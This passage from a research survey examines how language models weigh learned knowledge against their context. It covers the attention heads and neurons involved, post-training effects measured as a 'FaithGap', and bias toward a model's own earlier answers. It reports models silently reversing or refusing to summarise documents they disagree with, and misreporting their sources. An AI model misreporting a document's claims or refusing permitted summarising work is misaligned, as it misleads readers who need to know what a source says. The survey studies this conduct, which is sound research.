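The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token up to position $i$. The matrix $W$, fixed after training, transforms that information. A head can therefore take the vector at "Italy" and add a vector at the end of the prompt that makes "Italy" more probable.

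A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in that position's vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. Researchers often describe these layers as a memory, because a pattern that stands for Paris can cause the layer to add a vector that makes "France" more probable.

The candidate answer "Italy" starts at its own position in the prompt, while "France" builds up at the word "Paris". In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured this build-up in GPT-2 small with prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". At the second mention of the subject, the first feed-forward layer raised the average logit of the true answer from 0.9 to 1.93.

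The network computes its prediction at the last token, so information about both the learned answer and the false one in the prompt has to reach that position. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, worked out the order in which information arrives by blocking attention from the last token to other words, a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, information about the relation ("capital of") arrived first, then the subject, and then the candidate answers, mostly in the second half of the network. The learned answer came largely from the subject, and the false answer from the place where the prompt stated it.

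The two answers therefore meet as additions to one vector, at the last token and in the later layers. If one treats the final rescaling as fixed, the gap between their logits splits into separate contributions:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Italy}) - \text{logit}(\text{France}) = \Delta_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} \Delta + \sum_{\text{feed-forward layers}} \Delta$$

Each $\Delta$ is how much more one part adds to "Italy" than to "France", and $\Delta_0$ comes from the last token's initial vector. A positive total puts "Italy" ahead. Researchers call this way of reading intermediate results the logit lens. It is less reliable in early layers, and it captures a part's direct contribution but not its effects on later parts.

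Recall and copying don't divide cleanly between feed-forward layers and attention heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small that carries a country's name to the last position and can itself turn that name into the capital's.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, calculated $\Delta$ for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that gave a country the wrong capital. Some heads, which they called memory heads, consistently favoured the learned answer, and others favoured the answer in the context. They multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed its effect. Across about 63,000 prompts, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of learned answers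 fell from 43% to 4%.

That is a large effect for one head, but amplifying the same head raised learned answers only to 50%. The head also dealt mainly with geographical words. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, reversing it reduced both kinds of answer and produced more output that matched neither. The head Yu and colleagues found therefore recalls places rather than acting as a general switch between memory and context.

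Jin and colleagues instead looked for groups of attention heads, ranking the heads in eight models with up to 13 billion weights on questions about capital cities. Switching off the heads that worked against learned answers raised the average share of those answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing the ones that worked against context answers raised that average from 50.3% to 88.8%. The effect carried over to other questions but was often weaker. In GPT-2 XL, learned answers rose from 59% to 98% on capitals, but only from 37% to 51% on another dataset, Country.

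Ortu and colleagues found that a model can give the learned answer without promoting it much. In GPT-2 small, two heads accounted for about 70% of all head contributions favouring the true answer. Both attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its logit. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five instead raised the share to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

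Even when a document is correct, an attention head can attend to the right words and still make them less likely to appear in the answer, so a map of a model's attention doesn't show which source it is following.

### When the source is a real document

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B-chat using the longer documents and annotated responses in RAGTruth rather than one-line prompts. To explain hallucinations, they proposed that copying heads fail to carry the document's information through to the answer, while some late feed-forward layers, which they call knowledge FFNs, add too much parametric knowledge.

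A copying head is one whose matrix $W$ tends to raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Sun and colleagues estimated this tendency from the weights alone, then scored each head's use of the context as the model wrote. For every new token, they took the 10% of context tokens that received most attention from the head, averaged their final-layer vectors, and compared the average with the new token's own final-layer vector:

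$$\text{context score} = \cos\left(\bar{x}_{\text{attended}},\, x_n\right)$$

For feed-forward layers, they used the logit lens to get a probability distribution over next tokens just before the layer and another just after it. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\text{knowledge score} = \text{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}\right)$$

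The context score was higher in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. This difference was generally larger in heads with a stronger tendency to copy (a correlation of 0.41). The knowledge score was higher in hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. The context score measures how closely the output resembles the text that a head attended to. A hallucinated passage departs from the document by definition, so almost any head might score lower on it, whatever caused the error. The knowledge score registers every change a layer makes to the prediction, including changes in grammar or style, so it can't show that the layer added a stored fact.

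Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention patterns of the 32 strongest copying heads with random weights and, separately, multiplied the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. So truthful responses depend on copying heads, and these FFNs can make them less likely at ten times their normal strength. But hallucinations occur at normal strength, so strengthening the heads and weakening the FFNs is a more direct test. That reduced hallucinations to some extent, as judged by GPT-4o.

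The role of the feed-forward layers is the less certain half of the explanation. Jin and colleagues found that switching off late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL had little or no effect on its answers. Both results could be right, since they come from different models and removing a part is a different test from amplifying it. But they don't support a general rule that late feed-forward layers override the context.

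For hallucinated passages, Sun and colleagues checked which part of the document had received the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether it was the relevant part. The answer was yes in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually found the right part of the document and lost the information afterwards. They suspect that attention heads that suppress copying, like the two in GPT-2 small, cause this loss, but they did not test this.

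It is less clear how much of this concerns clinging to a learned answer. RAGTruth's hallucinations include unsupported additions as well as contradictions. Late feed-forward layers also added more in hallucinated responses than in truthful responses to questions the model could answer without the document. High knowledge scores may therefore often come from a model filling a gap with a guess, rather than from firm knowledge overriding the text.

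### What sets the balance

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where in the network a model selects between the context and what it learned in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question about the same false statement in two ways, depending on whether the prompt said to ignore the context or to use only the context. Copying attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other, in layers 12 to 16, was enough to switch the answer. The context's answer became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers encode which source to use and later ones retrieve the answer.

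They went on to find a single direction in the vector after layer 16 that carries this choice. If $h$ is that vector and $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the intervention replaces one component of $h$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The model should follow the context when $c = 6$ and its own knowledge when $c = -6$. For example, when told that the capital of France is London, it should answer London at $c = 6$ and Paris at $c = -6$. Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction, set $c$ by hand, and counted a question as correct only if both answers were right. The model succeeded on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the instruction was in the prompt. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which did not have the special training. Similar directions worked in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

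This is good evidence that a simple internal setting can control the choice. It also fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that a one-line instruction affected models more than anything else. But Minder and colleagues found the direction by training on explicit instructions. Forcing it to a high or low value shows what the model can do, but not whether a low value is why a model ignores a document in ordinary use. The method also worked less well when the model had to calculate with the false statement instead of copying an answer from it.

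In September 2025, Tighidet and colleagues tested the role of entropy neurons, another candidate, found in small numbers in the last feed-forward layer. Their output points mostly in directions that have little effect when the model compares its final vector with the vocabulary, so they hardly affect the ranking of tokens directly. But a large addition in one of these directions causes the final rescaling to shrink the rest of the vector, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. Earlier work had linked these neurons to attention heads that copy from the context and suggested that the neurons suppress copying.

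To test this, Tighidet and colleagues replaced each entropy neuron's activity with its average over the dataset, and classified the model's answers as following the context, its memory, or neither. They compared the results with those from 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size. In the table, the second column gives the share of prompts on which the answer's source changed, and the third gives the percentage of random sets with a lower share. The last two columns show how many answers of the other two kinds switched to following the context, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

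| Model | Source changed (%) | Percentile | From memory to context (%) | From neither to context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 98 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 92.5 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 99 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 91 | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 99 | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in choosing between memory and context. The effect is unusual for so few neurons, at most 0.2% of the layer, but the source changed on no more than 1 prompt in 100, and in Pythia and Mistral the result falls short of the usual 95% threshold. In four of the five models, the main shift to the context came from answers that had matched neither source. Only Mistral's answers shifted clearly from memory to context, which is the change that would matter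 for clinging. Entropy neurons may slightly suppress copying from the context, but they explain very little of why a model keeps a learned answer.

### From one-fact prompts to conversations

Most of these studies use one template, one false fact and a model with fewer than 10 billion weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. The earlier finding that a clear gap between the two answers opens only in the second half of the network held up in every model family.

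The balance between the learned answer and the context answer was far less stable. When asked "What is the capital of [country]?" after a false statement, the chat version of Qwen3-14B never gave the learned answer. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it gave the learned answer 95% of the time. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B. An attention head's measured role may be just as unstable. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which memory heads and context heads swapped roles after slight changes in the conflict.

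In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied models that had learned two inconsistent facts about the same subject. They found no attention heads dedicated to resolving such conflicts in general. Heads that specialise in a single fact were far more common for invented people and places than for real ones, and interventions worked much better on the invented ones. The study concerns only conflicts within a model's memory, but it suggests that neat circuits are easier to find in artificial material.

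In a conversation, a model's earlier answer also becomes part of the context, where the model can copy it instead of recalling it again. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true statement followed by a false one, and it gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. It now copied that answer from the first statement instead of recalling it from the subject. Similarly, once ChatGPT had answered "three" to Husk, copying heads could copy "three" as easily as "four", so the wrong answer could have persisted without any failure to copy.

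Repetition could strengthen this effect. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed the context to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, although the second statement added no evidence. In a dispute, the user and the model both repeat themselves, and these experiments don't show whose repetitions would have more influence.

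Who said something also seems to matter. When Jeripity Venkata told GPT-5.5 what it had previously answered and then gave it a false statement in the same message, it followed the false statement 98.2% of the time. The rate was 84.0% when the earlier answer was a separate turn, though the wording of the two prompts also differed. Most circuit studies can't detect such a difference because their prompts have no speakers. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, gave plain text even to chat models to keep the comparison with other models fair.

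These accounts are harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because the additions described above settle only one token at a time. Over many tokens, a model could copy a correction faithfully into its reasoning, generate arguments against it, and then copy its own conclusion into the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues included three reasoning models but allowed every model only ten tokens, too few for any of this to happen.

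## How training after pretraining makes models override a source

Pretraining produces some attention heads that recall learned answers and others that copy from the prompt, and post-training changes the balance between them. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion weights with the same models after tuning to follow instructions. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. But when the prompt stated a falsehood in one short sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the pretrained models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned versions 22% to 37%.

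Post-training made these models less likely to accept a bare assertion, even though instruction tuning trains models to go along with the user. Pandere and colleagues consider the change reasonable, because a bare assertion is weak evidence. When a longer passage described Messi as a basketball player with an NBA career, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time, almost as often as the pretrained ones. When writing summaries, however, post-trained models also override detailed and authoritative documents.

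### Reporting a claim that the model believes is false

A summary should report what a document claims, even if the claim is false. Someone may need to know what a misleading report says to rebut it, and a system that takes notes from medical records has to keep the symptoms a patient described, even if they make little medical sense. A model can repeat a claim without endorsing it, and can flag a claim that appears false, so its stored knowledge of the subject should matter little. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that knowledge conflicts have little effect on tasks that need little stored knowledge, and summarising seems to be one of them.

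Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, still found large effects. Their dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document makes a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other makes a claim they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

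The study classes 386 of the pairs as safety topics, including health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes. Another 248 concern harmless facts and mathematics. The remaining 306 concern contested questions on which models should have no firm belief, such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness.

The models had to summarise each document in one sentence, and another model sorted the results into eight types. The table illustrates these types for a document in which a study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

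| Type of output | Illustration | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Faithful |
| Report with a separate note | The same, then "[Note: this contradicts established science.]" | Faithful |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely claimed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
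| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |
| Reframing | "This is a satire of a scientific study." | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | Unfaithful |
| Silent reversal | "A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |

The main measure, the FaithGap, compares the two halves of the dataset:

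$$\text{FaithGap} = F_{\text{agree}} - F_{\text{disagree}}$$

where $F_{\text{agree}}$ is the percentage of faithful outputs for documents whose claim the model accepts, and $F_{\text{disagree}}$ is the percentage for documents whose claim it rejects. A gap of zero means that the model's beliefs make no difference to how faithfully it reports.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (versions of models saved at particular points in training). All were more faithful to documents they agreed with than to others, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Poor summarising skills can't explain this, because every checkpoint was faithful to at least 94% of the documents it agreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It was faithful to 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. The average gap was 31 points on safety topics, 17 on facts and mathematics, and about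 zero on contested questions, which suggests that a model overrides a document only when it has a firm belief.

*Task Matters* warns that a model acting as judge may be biased by its own knowledge. To check for this, five people classified 100 of the outputs, and their majority verdict on whether an output was faithful matched the judge's every time.

The gap generally grew with model size, from 7.2 points for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to 26.1 for the one with 70 billion. Larger models have learned more and are more confident in it, so there is more for a source to conflict with. But size alone is not enough to widen the gap. Among Tulu 3 models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, it was 6.3 points at 8 billion weights and 4.2 at 70 billion.

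### What each stage of training adds

Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are open model families with published intermediate checkpoints, so one can track their FaithGap through post-training. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the FaithGap in percentage points.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
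|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Tulu 3 70B changed the most. After fine-tuning, it was faithful to 90.9% of the documents on safety topics that it disagreed with, but after DPO this fell to 36.3%. Silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, and all other unfaithful outputs, such as hedges and editorial labels, rose from 2.9% to 16.8%. These figures don't quite support the claim by Zahraei and colleagues that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would make an override visible, because visible overrides also increased, though by much less than silent ones.

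The DPO formula explains how such a change could come about. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $\beta$ is a fixed positive number, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable than it was under $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the rejected one becomes less probable. The formula contains no term for faithfulness, so DPO's effect on faithfulness depends on which responses the pairs favour.

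Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs penalise the two possible mistakes unequally. If responses are judged on whether they are helpful and harmless, a faithful summary of a harmful falsehood will tend to be the rejected response. The model then learns that passing on such a claim is penalised but misreporting a document is not, and it generalises this to other claims it treats as clearly false.

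A test of this explanation used the Tulu 3 reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer, to compare faithful and unfaithful responses built from templates. The model scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs on contested questions and 79% on safety topics, so it does not generally penalise faithfulness to harmful claims. It had no preference on health and safety misinformation, and it scored the faithful response higher in only 23% of pairs on plain factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Those errors are harmless, so the result looks more like a preference for true statements than a penalty for dangerous ones.

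They also ran the training on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, following the Tulu 3 recipe. The gap was 9.7 points after fine-tuning and 21.8 after DPO, so fine-tuning accounted for about 44% of it, a much larger share than in the published Tulu 3 checkpoints. They then repeated the run without the examples in which the assistant refuses, warns or moderates. This reduced the final gap on safety topics from 40.4 points to 32.9, but the gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8 to 25.0. About four-fifths of the gap on safety topics remained, although they call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on those topics. One possible reason is that the filter kept examples in which the assistant only corrects a factual error.

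Another experiment started from the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B and replaced the usual DPO data with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with. The gap rose from 6.3 points before this training to 10.7 points after it, compared with 21.6 points for the standard DPO version under the same prompt. The improvement over standard DPO may therefore come from leaving out the usual pairs.

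The effect of DPO also depends on the task. The next table gives the FaithGap for Tulu 3 70B on the same documents under different instructions.

| Task | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the document in one sentence | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Answer a question about the study's conclusion | 13.0 | 35.1 |
| Choose whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither | 34.1 | 37.5 |
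| Copy out the conclusion | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Even before DPO, the fine-tuned model often denied in the multiple-choice task that a document supported a claim the document plainly stated. DPO added little to this tendency, but it made a similar one appear in the model's summaries. The small gap for copying shows that the model could still reproduce the claim. Claude was an exception, with a gap of 45.4 points when copying the conclusion.

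These results don't include pretrained models, so they don't show how much of the gap exists before post-training. Zahraei and colleagues took a fixed set of summaries and calculated how probable each was under every OLMo 3 7B checkpoint, including the pretrained one. Overall, faithful summaries were more probable than unfaithful ones at every checkpoint. On safety topics, this margin was smaller at the end of post-training than before it, with a sharp dip at DPO, while on other topics it ended up larger.

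### Reasoning before the summary

Asking a model to think step by step about what the document claims widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But the gap narrowed in all four Tulu 3 checkpoints that had been through DPO, for example from 31.2 to 26.1 points in the 70B model.

Claude's rate of faithful summaries fell from 66.7% to 10.3% for claims it rejected and from 99.0% to 42.4% for claims it accepted, so the gap between them hardly changed, at 32.1 points. In about two-thirds of its written reasoning about claims it rejected, Claude argued that the document was untrustworthy and gave that as a reason not to report it. Some suspicion was fair, because the documents are generic templates that cite a huge study without giving any data. Claude also became less likely to report claims it accepted, so it was probably reacting to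 the artificial text as well as to the claim.

With real text, reasoning instead made summaries more faithful. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. On average, 40.9% of the direct summaries were unfaithful, compared with 30.5% with reasoning, and the rate fell in every model. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. Hedging was the most common failure, but the judge was told to count even "according to the document" as hedging. Attributing a claim to its author is often good practice when summarising a personal post. The study also had no matching posts with true claims, so it is unclear how much of the hedging came from disagreement.

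### Greater accuracy, less faithfulness

Models also correct errors that have nothing to do with safety. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay. The essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary calls him Chinese and puts him in the right era, which hides the mistake the teacher needs to see.

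They measured this by changing names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The first method automatically replaced each detail with a word of similar meaning, and the second had GPT-4o choose a plausible substitute of the same kind. When GPT-4o summarised the texts, it restored the original detail in 5.35% of cases with the first method and 2.11% with the second. These rates are low partly because a short summary leaves out most details. Among the details that appeared in a summary, in original or changed form, GPT-4o restored about a third with the first method and a tenth with the second. For details central to the text, the overall rates were 20.5% and 7.0%.

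Larger models generally made more of these corrections. With the first method, the rate was 1.88% for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.78% for Llama 3.1 8B. But o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, had the highest rate, at 7.65%. The study only tested finished models, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible. Its automatic check also counted any output that contained the original but not the substitute as a correction, whatever the reason.

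Attempts to make models more accurate can have a similar side effect. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that adjust a model's internal activity or its token probabilities while it runs, so that it makes better use of what it learned. These methods aren't post-training, because they don't change the weights, but the results show what can happen when a model relies more on its memory. The models had to answer questions by combining false facts given in the prompt, for example that Stan Lee created a certain wrestling programme and that the official language of the United States is German.

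Every method made Llama 2 chat models follow the supplied facts less often. TruthX, for example, raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 37.6% to 54.2%, but when the model wrote out its reasoning, the share of answers that followed the supplied facts fell from 82.5% to 26.5%. This relative fall of 67.9% is the largest in the main results, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 69.7%.

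These methods can make a model worse at following supplied facts without making it more accurate. Another method, ITI, left accuracy on the same test almost unchanged, at 37.0%, but lowered the rate of following the supplied facts from 81.3% to 67.5%. A third method made a larger Llama 2 model worse on both tests. Some of the loss may therefore be general damage to the model. But Bi and colleagues also found that every method made learned answers more probable and answers from the context less probable, so part of the loss is a shift towards memory.

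### How far this applies to correct documents

The overrides in these studies mostly replace false claims with true ones, which may help a reader who wants to learn about vaccines or the solar system. But a summary that reverses a document's claim without saying so misreports the document. One document in FaithConflict asserted that children of same-sex parents suffer psychological damage, and GPT-4o summarised it as an international study that "found no evidence" of harm, which would mislead anyone trying to find out what the document said.

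Other failures are much more open. More than half of Claude's unfaithful direct summaries were refusals, nearly all of them for documents about social groups. It faithfully summarised only 25% of the documents containing stereotypes, compared with 88% of those containing health or science misinformation. On facts and mathematics, it mostly failed by reporting the claim and then correcting it. The FaithGap barely distinguishes these open failures from silent reversals. After DPO, Tulu 3 70B had almost as large a gap as Claude, but it silently reversed 46.9% of the safety documents it disagreed with, while Claude reversed 1.3%.

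The instruction to summarise in one sentence was also ambiguous. When Zahraei and colleagues added that the model should report only what the document states, GPT-4o's faithfulness to documents it disagreed with rose from 79% to 96%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 83% to 97%. Claude's rose only from 67% to 76%. Gemma 3 12B's fell from 87% to 80%, because it had often reported the claim with a note of disagreement, which the new instruction ruled out.

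Zahraei and colleagues distinguish these behaviors from hallucination, which they define as inventing content absent from the source. Under the broader definition by Huang and colleagues, a silent reversal is a context inconsistency and therefore a faithfulness hallucination. A refusal does not count as one because it contains no claim about the document.

None of these experiments directly tests whether models reject correct input. The models were faithful to nearly all the documents they agreed with, but a direct test would need true documents that contradict a model's mistaken beliefs. If models override a document because it contradicts their beliefs, they should do so whether or not it is true. For example, FaithConflict treats as false the claim that researchers have proved that P equals NP, which would settle a famous problem in computer science. If such a proof appeared, a model trained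 earlier might misreport the announcement in the same way.

Tests suggest that such overrides are less common when models answer questions. Four of Jeripity Venkata's five models, given only a false statement and a question, followed the statement at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most confident about. The models in *ClashEval* rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was correct. But both tests dealt mostly with ordinary facts. Overrides seem more likely when a true report, such as a finding that a vaccine has a harmful side effect, resembles misinformation that a model has learned to resist. FaithConflict has no documents of this kind.

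## Why a model favours the answer it has already given

When a model answers a question a second time, its first answer is usually in the context. Unlike a document or a user's correction, that answer normally adds no evidence, because the model produced it from the same question with the same weights. The exception is an answer whose reasoning is no longer in the context, since it preserves the result of work the model would have to repeat. Otherwise, having already given an answer should not make a model more confident in it.

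In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet this standard. They borrowed the term "choice-supportive bias" from research on human decisions to describe a model being more confident in an answer only because it sees that it has already given it.

### Two answers with advice in between

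People can't forget an answer on request. A language model has access to its earlier turns only as text in the context, so a researcher can record its answer and its confidence and then take both away. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model receives a question with two options, for example whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option is 50% above or below the right one.
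2. The model chooses one. The researchers take its probability for each option as its confidence, after rescaling the probabilities to fit its accuracy on 40,000 other questions.
3. A second prompt repeats the question and the first answer, or puts "xx" in place of that answer. It then describes advice from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it, or is also replaced by "xx". The other model doesn't exist.
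4. The model gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.

In the main tests, Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Under opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. The overall averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Those changes came from random sampling and small differences between the prompts. Keeping an answer without new information is reasonable, but Gemma also became more confident. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that starts from the model's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule, using the adviser's stated accuracy. Without advice, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer almost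 exactly matched the ideal observer's on average when that answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points higher when it was visible.

Most of the opposing advice was wrong, so these figures don't measure how often Gemma rejected a correction. The experimental condition determined the advice, regardless of the truth, and Gemma got about three-quarters of such questions right without help.

### Three other explanations

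Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the visible letter without looking at the question again. They used a task that the model always got right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was not just copying. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on this trivial task, which means the visible answer had some influence even when it was plainly false. Copying could matter more on questions where the model is unsure.

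A second possibility is that models favour anything in the context over what they have to recall. In the next test, the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 of them, so the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. The bias remained, and answers changed 17.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The paper is inconsistent about whether this gap is significantly smaller than the original one, but a preference for the context can't explain most of the effect.

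The third test kept an answer visible but attributed it to another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own, and suggest a drive for self-consistency. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave a reason to discount its answer. In related tests, reported in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang et al. (2025) found that the bias also varied greatly with how they built the prompt, and was stronger when the agents appeared to be in control.

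### Too much weight on opposing advice

The 85.0% rate under opposing advice suggests a second error, which is giving that advice too much weight. With two options, as in the Olympic example, a model following Bayes' rule would switch only if the adviser's accuracy were higher than its own confidence. Yet when its first answer was hidden and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time at confidence levels up to 96%. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 77% for one with 50% accuracy. Advice with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, as the prompt stated, so it should not have changed any answers.

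On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. The ratio was 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. Supporting advice raised confidence only slightly more than it should have, with a ratio of about 1.1 for Gemma 3 12B.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this difference as a special sensitivity to contradiction. Part of it may come from the confidence scale, because confidence that starts high has little room to rise. Suppose a model is 80% confident, receives advice from a source that is right 70% of the time, and gives all advice twice its proper weight (a $w$ of 2 in the earlier formula). Its confidence would fall 2.2 times as far as it should after opposing advice, but rise only 1.5 times as far after supporting advice. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the observed ratio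 for supporting advice was even lower.

When its answer was hidden, Gemma also could not detect that the advice opposed it. The result in this condition means that a recommendation of the less likely option moved the model too far. But Gemma still overweighted opposing advice when its answer was visible, at a ratio of 2.0 after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models too deferential, but they did not test models without that training.

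### How the two errors cancel

Gemma's average errors give a rough idea of how the two errors combine. Take again a model that is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy who disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the answer is hidden, the fall is 2.58 times as large as it should be, so confidence drops to 37% and the model switches. If the answer is visible, the fall is twice as large as it should be, which would take confidence to 46%, but seeing the answer raises it to 67%. These two large errors nearly cancel, so the model keeps its answer with nearly the right confidence.

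The table gives the average error in confidence for three models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model was too confident in its first answer.

| Model | First answer visible, no advice | First answer hidden, opposing advice | First answer visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21.0 | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +14.4 | −33.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | +13.6 | −31.2 | −25.0 |

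Gemma 3 27B would seem almost perfect if judged only by the last column. GPT-4o has similar errors in the first two columns, but opposing advice usually has the stronger effect when both influences are present. GPT-4o changed its answer after such advice in 83.8% of cases when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden. For o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the rates were 36.2% and 81.8%. Its confidence scores were not available, so the comparison with an ideal observer covers only the other models.

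The same model can therefore look stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether its earlier answer is in the context, how confident it was and how strongly someone objects. Removing the earlier answer can make the model too ready to accept a wrong correction. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), three scripted speakers unanimously gave a wrong answer to a question that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had just answered correctly. The model adopted the wrong answer 8% of the time when its own answer was visible and 89% of the time when a placeholder hid it.

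### Newer models and written answers

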